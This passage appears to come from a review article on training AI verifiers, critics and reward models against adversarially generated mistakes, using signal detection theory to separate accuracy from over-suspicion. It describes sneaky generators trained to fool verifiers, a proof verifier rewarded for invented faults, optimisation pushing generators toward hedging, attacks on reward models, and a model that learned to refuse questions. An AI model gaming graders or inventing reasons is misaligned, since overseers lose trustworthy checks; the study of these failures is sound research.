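The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee report these dynamics for only two of their eight rounds, and they didn't test whether a classifier could tell the two translators apart. In their reproduction of the original game, they stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover never caught up with the helpful one in that round. Either a strong verifier or a weak sneaky prover could have caused that.

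They also didn't test the solutions on people, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt that people would find them clear. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. By round 8, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers and answers 126. The solutions are so similar that a verifier can tell them apart only by noticing that the question asks for a total, and the correct one no longer includes the step that would show a reader why it is correct. If such examples are common, the solutions would be useful for training a verifier but would explain the answers poorly to a person.

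### Corrupting one step at a time

When a model is trained to alter single steps of a correct solution, the surrounding text stays the same, so there are fewer superficial clues to the error. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used this method for a verifier that judges individual steps. The generator earns +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches and −1 for a step that is still right. An automatic check compares the new step with the original to decide whether it is wrong, and also requires the two to be similar in length, wording and numbers.

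On a problem about rolling a die twice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Much later in training, it worked out the probabilities for two cases correctly but averaged them without weighting them by how likely each case was.

Half of the verifier's training steps come from the dataset's reference solutions and are all correct. The generator writes the other half, so the verifier could learn to recognise the generator's wording instead of its mistakes. The limits on each edit reduce this risk but don't remove it. Juneja and colleagues didn't check whether a classifier could separate the two sources. They did test the verifier on part of PRM800K, where a model wrote both the correct and the incorrect steps, so a verifier that simply rejected model-written steps would do badly. Their verifier had higher accuracy, precision and recall there than the others they trained.

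They also used the verifier to guide four language models on five sets of maths problems, and reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival verifier. Some of the averages in their table don't match the individual results, which give a gain of about 2.3 points. There was no gain on the set closest to the training data.

The verifier still missed one recurring kind of mistake, in which a solution applies a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case it accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to write errors of this kind. A model trained to write errors can therefore leave some kinds out, as CriticGPT's contractors did.

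### A critic that hunts for altered steps

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic in a similar game against a "sneaky generator". Both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generator first learned from PRM800K how to turn a right step into a wrong one, and the critic learned to write a short analysis of a step and then a verdict. In the game, the generator alters a step from a correct solution, and the critic judges it. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

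To check whether an altered step was really wrong, Chen and colleagues had a third model, the solver, continue the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the solver reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The generator also lost the game if its change failed to mislead the solver. Without that penalty, training in the game lowered the share of its changes that misled the solver from 21.5% to 12.1%.

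Here too the critic could have inferred the label from the source, since the solvers wrote the right steps and the sneaky generator wrote the wrong ones. But the team tested the critic on mistakes that other models had made naturally and people had labelled, where recognising the sneaky generator wouldn't help. On ProcessBench, with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two.

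Chen and colleagues report results on right and wrong steps separately for two other benchmarks. The sensitivity and criterion in the table are calculated here from their figures, using the signal detection formulas given earlier. DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models, but the critic was trained only on short ones.

| Benchmark | Round | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
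|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 0 | 74.2% | 67.8% | 1.11 | −0.09 |
| PRM800K | 1 | 86.1% | 59.4% | 1.32 | −0.42 |
| PRM800K | 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% | 1.40 | −0.03 |
| DeltaBench | 0 | 64.0% | 45.9% | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| DeltaBench | 1 | 49.3% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| DeltaBench | 2 | 52.8% | 68.2% | 0.54 | 0.20 |

On PRM800K, the first round made the critic more likely to reject steps. It caught 12 percentage points more of the wrong steps but also rejected 8 points more of the right ones. It also got better at telling wrong steps from right ones. It caught 86.1% of wrong steps while rejecting 40.6% of right ones, whereas a change in threshold alone would have meant rejecting about 49% of right ones to catch as many wrong ones. After the second round, the increased tendency to reject steps was gone, and the critic caught fewer wrong steps than after the first round but accepted far more right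 ones.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came in round 1, so the results only partly support the idea that a critic learns suspicion first and discrimination later. With 1,341 steps of each kind, the round 1 gain of 0.21 is nearly three times its standard error, while the further gain of 0.08 in round 2 is about the size of its standard error and could be chance. Chen and colleagues also produced the round 2 critic by training the round 0 critic on the data from both rounds, rather than by training the round 1 critic further. The larger and more varied dataset may have prevented the suspicion from developing.

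On DeltaBench, the critic improved by round 2 even though the share of wrong steps it flagged fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The untrained critic also flagged more than half of the right steps, so its warnings meant little. By round 2 it flagged far fewer right steps, and its sensitivity (its ability to tell wrong steps from right ones) had doubled, although it was still low. A developer who measured only the share of wrong steps flagged would have wrongly picked the round 1 critic on PRM800K and the untrained one on DeltaBench.

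The first round also moved the critic's criterion in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, making the critic more suspicious of PRM800K's steps and less suspicious of DeltaBench's. Training can therefore affect a critic's suspicion differently depending on the text. One possible reason is that the critic became wary of steps that look like PRM800K's, because the sneaky generator had learned to write mistakes from that dataset's wrong steps.

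Sensitivity also changes how the critic compares with other models. On DeltaBench, a Qwen process reward model trained on PRM800K flagged only 26.8% of wrong steps but accepted 90.1% of right ones. Chen and colleagues rank it well below their critic because the harmonic mean of these two rates is 41.3%, against 59.5% for the critic. But its sensitivity by the same calculation is 0.67, slightly higher than the critic's 0.54, so its main problem may be a threshold that suits shorter solutions. This comparison depends heavily on assuming the bell curves are equally wide, because the two models' thresholds are so far apart.

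### When one player is too strong

The second round improved the critic only when Chen and colleagues matched the improved generator with the original critic. They first matched it with the improved critic, and the generator won just 13.2% of the time. A critic trained on data from that game and the first round scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, down from 76.8% after the first round. Against the original critic, the generator won 32.5% of the time, and a critic trained on data from that game and the first round scored 77.7%.

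Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted, or that it could learn little more from such an uneven game. They don't report the 72.0% separately for right and wrong steps, so the drop could mean that the critic became more likely to call any step wrong, became worse at telling right steps from wrong ones, or both.

Mislabelled steps may also have contributed, as they do in hard-negative mining. An altered step can be sound and still make the solver fail, for example by setting up an approach that the solver can't finish. The game treats that step as wrong and penalises a critic for correctly accepting it. Suppose 3% of the altered steps are sound and both critics accept all of them. These sound steps would make up 9% of the generator's wins against the original critic, but 23% against the improved one.

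## Do these verifiers become too suspicious of correct answers?

Enrichment can make a verifier reject too many correct answers even if it learns its training data perfectly. If most of the answers it trained on were wrong, it will overestimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. A developer can calculate this bias and remove it. How often the verifier still rejects correct answers after that seems to depend largely on whether its training data also contained convincing correct answers.

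### When the error rate changes

Suppose a developer trains a verifier on answers of which 80% are wrong, and the verifier is well calibrated on them, so that 95% of the answers it calls 95% likely to be wrong really are wrong. The developer then uses it on answers of which only 10% are wrong. We can work out what a report of 95% now means with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of an error after reading the answer = odds before reading it × L

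Here L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common such an answer is among wrong answers than among right ones. In training, the odds that an answer was wrong were 80 to 20, or 4, before the verifier read it. A report of 95% means odds of 95 to 5, or 19, so L is 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75. In use, the odds before reading are 10 to 90, or 1/9, so the odds after reading are 4.75 ÷ 9 = 0.53, a probability of about 35%. Nearly two thirds of the answers that the verifier reports as 95% likely to be wrong are therefore right.

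The developer can correct the verifier's reported odds of an error without retraining, by multiplying them by the odds of an error in use and dividing by the odds of an error in training. Here that means dividing by 36, or subtracting about 3.6 from the log-odds that the network computes. The table applies the same calculation to other error rates.

| Share of answers wrong in use | What a report of 95% really means | Report needed for an even chance of error |
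|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% | 80% |
| 10% | 35% | 97.3% |
| 2% | 9% | 99.5% |

The developer needs to know the error rate in use, and can estimate it by checking a random sample of ordinary answers. The correction also assumes that L stays the same, meaning that wrong answers look the same in training and in use, and so do right answers. Enrichment breaks this assumption by design, because it replaces ordinary mistakes with persuasive ones.

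In the earlier example of an enriched set, all 80 wrong answers were assured, and so were 16 of the 20 right ones, so L for an assured answer was 100% ÷ 80% = 1.25. In the natural set, where half of all answers were wrong, L was 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5. If a verifier trained on the enriched set judges only by style, then even after correction for the natural error rate it reports a 56% chance of error for assured answers, although the true figure is 33%. It reports no chance of error for hesitant answers, although 75% of them are wrong. The correction removes the general suspicion caused by the changed error rate, but it can't remove the verifier's distrust of an assured style.

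A verifier trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer never learns how often answers are wrong. It can still learn to give answers lower scores because of their style, which changes the gap between the two scores in a pair. If developers later want it to accept or reject single answers, they have to set a threshold using labelled answers, with right and wrong ones in their natural proportions.

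### Proof verifiers trained on mostly flawed proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how error-heavy training data affects a verifier of university-level proofs. They selected proofs that an existing model judged inconsistently across repeated readings, and mathematicians labelled about 2,000 of them. Proofs chosen this way are mostly flawed. The table shows the verifier's results on 94 held-out proofs under different training setups, and each of the last three rows adds to the setup in the row above it. The sensitivity and criterion are calculated here from the paper's figures.

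| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Rewarded for its verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Rewarded for its verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Plus more labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| Plus repaired proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
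| Plus eight readings of each proof | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

The extra flawed proofs raised the rejection rates for both valid and flawed proofs by 8 or 9 points and left sensitivity unchanged, as you would expect if the verifier had become more suspicious in general. The team then added about 1,200 valid proofs. The models had used the mathematicians' corrections to repair their own flawed proofs, and the team kept the repairs that two stronger models accepted. With these added, the verifier rejected less than half as many valid proofs as before and still caught nearly as many flawed ones.

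A lower error rate in training would explain the change in criterion but not the jump in sensitivity from 1.01 to 1.63. A repaired proof shares its author and much of its text with the flawed original, so the verifier may have had to learn what the repair changed. Having more data may also have helped, but the team didn't test this by adding the same number of ordinary valid proofs instead. The test also had only 94 proofs. If half were valid, the rise in wrongly rejected proofs was about four proofs, which could easily be chance, and the later fall was about twelve.

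In the last row, the verifier accepts a proof only if it accepts it on all eight readings. If its errors were independent across readings, a verifier that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs on one reading would accept only 19% after eight. It accepted 79.4%, so it must reject nearly the same valid proofs each time. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote would therefore recover few of those proofs. Different models also share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

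General-purpose models vary widely in how suspicious they are. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs and 21.1% of valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% and 3.6%. GPT-5.5 scores much higher on Kong and colleagues' balanced score, at 76.0 against 54.4. Yet the models' sensitivities, which measure how well they tell flawed proofs from valid ones, are similar at 1.42 and 1.49. The two models may therefore differ mainly in how readily they reject proofs, though this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the bell curves for flawed and valid proofs are equally wide. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error.

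Most model-based verifiers are too lenient rather than too suspicious, according to Gupta and Joshi. One exception in their survey is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to catch than natural mistakes.

A verifier can become too suspicious without any training if its prompts are selected only for finding errors. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent search for prompts that would help a fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Together, the resulting 12 prompts caught all but three of the errors, but individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of valid proofs because the search did not reward accepting them. A second search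 aimed for accuracy on both flawed and valid proofs. In the resulting procedure, the model reads each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and the proof passes if the model accepts it at least eight times. This procedure accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer valid ones than ordinary prompts did.

### Checking whether the reported faults exist

A verifier that writes out its criticisms can also be right about an answer for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how their proof verifier could earn full reward this way. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

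1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

Suppose the verifier gives the $80 jacket answer a score of 0 and writes that 25% of $80 isn't $20. This objection is false and misses the real mistake, but the score matches the expert's, so the reward is 1. If the verifier makes the same objection to the $75 answer and scores it 0, the reward is 0. Inventing faults therefore reduces the reward only when the answer is correct. Enriching the training data with flawed answers makes this weakness worse because the habit is penalized less often. CriticGPT's invented bugs probably have a similar cause.

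Shao and colleagues addressed this by training a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's criticisms. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The team then retrained the verifier, multiplying its original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed only by invented faults could receive zero reward.

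The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The rise in ratings probably overstates the improvement, because the meta-verifier that gave the ratings also supplied the reward. The unchanged accuracy makes sense because the old reward already penalized the verifier for marking down a sound proof, so the new one mainly improved the reasons it gave for marking down flawed ones. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the verifier rejected valid proofs before and after the change.

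The competition results give some indirect evidence that the final system didn't routinely reject correct proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, only about 4% of valid proofs would pass all 64. But the system had revised these proofs for up to 16 rounds using the verifier's feedback, so the results don't show how often it would reject valid proofs that hadn't been revised this way.

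The team also used the meta-verifier to label new training data. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of several meta-verifications confirmed it. The system labelled a proof as flawed if enough of the harshest analyses passed this check, and as valid if the check confirmed no faults. It discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Without such a step, one invented fault could get a valid proof labelled as flawed and train the next verifier to reject it, just as a wrong answer key can in hard-negative mining.

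Several systems from 2026 check criticisms in a similar way, though they use the check at different points:

- Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier compares the verifier's reasons with an expert's annotation of the same proof. This is an easier job than judging the reasons unaided, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.
- *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images. When the verifier rejects an image, a separate model rewards it for naming a genuine problem.
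- *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reuses the approach to produce worked examples of checking a criticism, which the model then learns to imitate. The finished system doesn't run the check when it solves problems.
- *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof in a more rigid form, looks for errors, and then rules on whether each one is genuine. The second pass may dismiss an error only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies the missing reasoning. It isn't allowed to dispute the mathematics of the complaint, so it catches false alarms that the rewriting caused and lets others through.

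Kong and colleagues' results are the most informative of these because they compare a reward for the verdict alone with one that also covers the reasons. With the second reward, the verifier caught 5 percentage points more of the flawed proofs but rejected about as many valid ones (33.9%, compared with 34.5% under the first). So checking the reasons seems to help a verifier find real flaws, but fixing its tendency to reject valid proofs required including valid proofs in the training data.

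### Models trained only to resist persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison between one-sided and balanced training. The researchers trained language models to answer trivia questions while another speaker disagreed with them. The models weren't verifying answers, but they faced a related choice, since the other speaker's claim might be a persuasive error or a valid correction.

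The training data came from debates between two small models. At each turn a model wrote several replies, some under instructions to give way and others to resist. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every later reply that followed from it. Training then made the higher-scoring reply in a pair more likely. The resist-only version used pairs in which the model should keep a right answer, and the balanced version mixed these equally with pairs in which it should give up a wrong one.

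The team tested the models on new conversations, half of each kind. The table shows how often they ended up with the right answer.

| Model | Training | Started right, heard a wrong claim | Started wrong, heard a right claim | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
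| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training doubled the smaller model's ability to hold on to a right answer but cut its acceptance of valid corrections by two thirds. The larger model's acceptance of valid corrections fell even more, and it got no better at holding on to right answers. Its results also varied widely between training runs, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions.

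A one-sided test would have hidden all this by making the resist-only model look best. On a separate set of conversations in which the other speaker always argued for something false, the larger model adopted the falsehood 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training.

In resist-only data, the other speaker is always wrong, which is an extreme case of a changed error rate. A model can score perfectly by always disagreeing, without weighing what the speaker says. The correction by Bayes' rule can't fix this, because it requires some right claims in the training data to compare with the wrong ones.

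The balanced models had learned to compare the two answers. In an analysis of the smaller model, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative correctly predicted whether it would switch in 96% of cases. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. This model adopted whichever answer it already found more plausible, but balanced training hadn't taught it to examine arguments for flaws, so it could still accept an error that seemed more plausible to it than the correct answer.

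Unlike these models, a verifier has no earlier answer of its own to defend, and it usually trains on at least some correct answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how suspicious a typical enriched verifier will become. It does suggest that training only on persuasive wrong messages can teach a model to reject right and wrong messages alike, and that adding persuasive right ones can prevent this. Kong and colleagues' results with repaired proofs suggest the same for verifiers. In *SPC*, the critic became more suspicious on one benchmark after one round of training and less suspicious after the next, so the effect doesn't always last, even when a game keeps supplying new errors.

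### People trained to spot misinformation

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. In an online game called Bad News, players spread misinformation and learn six common techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. The designers call this inoculation, because a weak dose of misinformation is supposed to protect people from stronger doses later. In *Good News about Bad News*, a randomised trial from 2020, the game lowered people's ratings of how reliable fake headlines were by 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

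Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed that trial and four other studies of Bad News and a similar game. They used signal detection theory to separate changes in sensitivity from changes in criterion. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games didn't improve sensitivity and mostly made people rate all news as less reliable. In the 2020 trial, players' sensitivity rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while their readiness to call news false rose by 0.47.

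Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who work on inoculation, replied with a larger analysis of the same kind, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved sensitivity without making people more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found the opposite for inoculation and for media literacy training. In that analysis, only paying people for correct judgements improved sensitivity without changing the criterion. The two analyses can't both be right about inoculation in general, though they may cover different mixtures of games, videos and headlines.

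Newer trials of Bad News haven't settled the matter. An Indian study had found a clear gain in sensitivity, but everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the study with 150 people in *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), swapping the order of the sets for half of them. Neither sensitivity nor suspicion changed significantly. With only two true and six fake headlines in each set, such studies can easily produce conflicting results.

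Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added exercises with feedback after the game. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one experiment with 2,558 people, the game alone increased suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations, and the game with feedback increased it by 0.16. Sensitivity improved only with the feedback, and only slightly, by 0.06.

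Seabrooke and colleagues suggest two reasons for the game's weak effect on sensitivity. The game teaches people very little about recognising true news, and some of the techniques it warns against also appear in reputable newspapers. Both reasons apply equally well to verifiers. A verifier trained on polished mistakes faces the same difficulty if correct answers are polished too.

Other ways of fighting misinformation can also make people doubt true news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false statements on a four-point scale. In the United States, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered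 the ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation without putting it in context lowered the ratings of false statements by 0.14 points and of true ones by 0.13.

Most of the posts made Polish participants more sceptical of true statements, but none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the team surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The harm also depends on how common misinformation is. People see far more true news than false, so a small loss of trust in all news can outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false news. Similarly, a verifier's false alarms matter more when few of the answers it judges are wrong.

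The comparison between people and verifiers is limited by differences in how they learn and what they judge. Someone who plays a 15-minute game or reads two posts may just decide to be more careful, and can drop that decision a week later. Training on thousands of labelled examples changes a verifier's parameters, and the change stays until someone trains it again. The verifier also gets a correction after each example, which most of these people never did. A headline seldom contains evidence that it is false, so readers have to rely on its style and what they already know. A wrong solution to a maths problem usually contains its mistake, which gives a verifier a better chance of learning something other than suspicion.

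## Does the skill hold up on new errors and under optimisation?

A verifier can catch more of the errors it trained on, without rejecting more right answers, and still do badly in use. Some of the answers it has to judge will contain new errors of the same kind, made by the same models on similar problems. Others will come from different or stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtler. Answers that a generator or a search has optimised against the verifier's score are the hardest to judge.

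A verifier that has learned only to distrust style can do well on new errors if they are as polished as the ones it trained on, but optimisation should expose it. In the two-weight model, r = a·f + b·s, suppose training has left a, the weight on being free of flaws, at 0.5 and b, the weight on sounding assured, at −2. The assured $80 jacket answer then scores −2. Correcting the price and keeping the tone raises the score to −1.5, while keeping the wrong price and adding "I think" raises it to 0. Reinforcement learning will therefore push the generator much harder toward hedging than toward the right price. If b is zero, only correcting the price raises the score. A verifier that relies on a tell fails in the same way as one that distrusts style.

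However, failing under optimisation doesn't prove that a verifier judges by style. It may detect most flaws but miss a few, and optimisation can succeed by exploiting just one of those.

### Code verifiers trained on easy mistakes

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested how well verifiers of computer programs perform under several kinds of change. Weaker and stronger versions of four open model families wrote solutions to programming-contest problems, and the team ran each program on about 25 test cases. They made lists of two to five programs, each with exactly one program that passed every test, and the verifier had to pick that program without running any code. The verifier was trained on 50,000 lists of programs from the weaker models, in which every wrong program failed at least half of its tests.

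All the programs in a list came from the same model, so the verifier couldn't find the right one by recognising which model wrote it. The table shows how often verifiers of three sizes picked the right program on problems that were not in the training data. Random choice would succeed 32.1% of the time.

| Change from training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems only | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
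| Programs by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Edits that favour the wrong programs | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier's skill carried over well to programs by stronger models, where it lost only 4 points, and less well to nearly correct programs, where it lost 21. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger generators' errors were much harder to catch. The two results are compatible if errors are hard to catch because they are subtle, since the stronger models' wrong programs in this evaluation also failed at least half of their tests.

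The misleading edits exploited known biases of language-model judges to make wrong programs look better and right ones look worse. They lowered the largest verifier's score by only 4 points, so it seems to have relied mostly on the code itself. But the team chose the edits in advance, and a generator optimised against this verifier might find edits that mislead it more.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also removed parts of the training recipe one at a time:

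- **Reasoning traces.** At 14 billion parameters, a verifier that gave short explanations averaged 54.3% across the four tests. One that started from a model trained to reason at length averaged 62.7% with the same limit on length, and 80.5% with a limit four times as high. On nearly correct programs, the three scored 44.2%, 54.6% and 66.8%. The smallest verifier gained much less from reasoning.
- **Negative samples.** Here these are the verifier's own wrong verdicts, not wrong programs. Training only on its right verdicts lowered the average by about 12.6 points at every size. For the largest verifier, though, it cost less than 2 points on nearly correct programs.
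- **On-policy training.** This means training on verdicts that the current verifier writes, instead of a fixed set collected beforehand. It was worth 23.3 points on average to the smallest verifier and 6.7 to the largest, but nothing to the largest on nearly correct programs. Part of the smallest verifier's gain was in formatting, since with the fixed set it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time.

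For the largest verifier, longer reasoning was the only one of these that helped much with subtle bugs. This fits the idea that a verifier has to work through the particular program to find such a bug, and can't rely on general cues instead. The verifier that gave short explanations and the one that reasoned at length started from different models, so the length of reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

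None of these verifiers trained on nearly correct programs, so the study doesn't show how much training on harder examples would have helped. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a verifier trained on easy and medium geometry problems beat a majority vote among the candidate answers by 3.3 points on hard problems. When its training data also included candidate answers to hard problems, that lead rose to 10.5 points. Training only on hard problems worked about as well for hard problems but made the verifier worse on easier ones. These results concern hard questions, not persuasive errors specifically, but they suggest that a developer should add difficult examples to the ordinary data instead of replacing that data.

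### Mistakes by stronger models

For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3 at finding the first error on this benchmark, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the generators are weaker and most problems have a short final answer. The weakest verifiers failed by accepting nearly every step.

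The problems were also harder, which explains some of the drop, but the same pattern appeared within the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as verifiers, and all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, more easily than errors by the other two.

Naik and colleagues examined flawed olympiad proofs that smaller verifiers had accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes the verifier repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and accepted it. Other times the verifier filled in a missing part of the argument and accepted the proof without mentioning the gap. Neither failure depends on how confident the proof sounds, so teaching a verifier to distrust confidence wouldn't fix either.

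In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training on one kind of mistake helps with another. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with the same recipe on two datasets: PRM800K, which consists largely of mined convincing mistakes, and a new set of 10,634 proofs by Claude models. The Claude models wrote each step both in ordinary language and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The first step to fail Lean's check was labelled as the first wrong step, and a second model filtered out failures that concerned only the formal code. The Claude models were trying to write correct proofs and had not been asked to make mistakes.

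The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger model that the team prompted but didn't train. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean-labelled proofs | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Lean-labelled proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
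| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Each dataset helped most with solutions like its own. PRM800K worked better on the shorter solutions in ProcessBench, where the Lean-labelled proofs gave almost no improvement, while the Lean-labelled proofs worked better on long proofs. Some of the gain on Hard2Verify probably came from better formatting. The untrained model scored only 37.1, below the 50 expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The gap of nearly 10 points between the two trained verifiers is therefore more informative than their gains over the untrained model.

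General mathematical training can't explain these gains. Another copy of the model was trained to solve problems, and its solving accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but as a verifier it did slightly worse than the untrained model on all four outside benchmarks.

The verifier trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although human graders had marked only about 30% as fully correct. So this verifier missed most of the errors in newer proofs, despite being trained on an earlier generator's convincing mistakes. When it chose among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The verifier trained on Lean-labelled proofs reached 35.9%, still a small gain for best-of-n selection.

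The two datasets differ in problem type, generator and labelling rule, as well as in how their developers chose the mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of training on proofs. The experiment therefore shows only that a verifier's skill with one generation's mistakes can be of little use on the next generation's, not whether mining helped or hurt transfer.

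Counting correct verdicts can also overstate a verifier's skill on strong models' proofs. When Kong and colleagues counted only rejections with sound reasons, GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

### Do judges miss their own mistakes?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how well models judge incorrect programs that passed a weak set of tests. Two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs without running them and scored how likely each was to be correct. The table shows how often a judge would rank a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

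| Judge | Programs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | The judge's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.639 |

The judges scored just as low on each other's programs as on their own, with all four combinations of judge and author between 0.592 and 0.639. The difficulty therefore came mainly from the programs. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out that judges are also slightly worse at spotting their own errors.

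A strong model's wrong programs are probably subtler, which would fit the drop that Venkatkrishna and colleagues found on nearly correct code. The audit was exploratory and covered only two judges and one collection of short programming tasks. Most of the wrong programs had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so the judges may have been recognising tasks with weak tests more than bugs. Even so, a developer who trains and tests a verifier on a cheap model's errors could overestimate how well it will work on a stronger model's. A judge can score 0.89 on the cheap model's errors and about 0.6 on the errors of a model as strong as itself.

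### Training on text that fools a reward model

A developer can also prepare a reward model for optimisation by optimising against it first. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. They paired each successful response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and automatically labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

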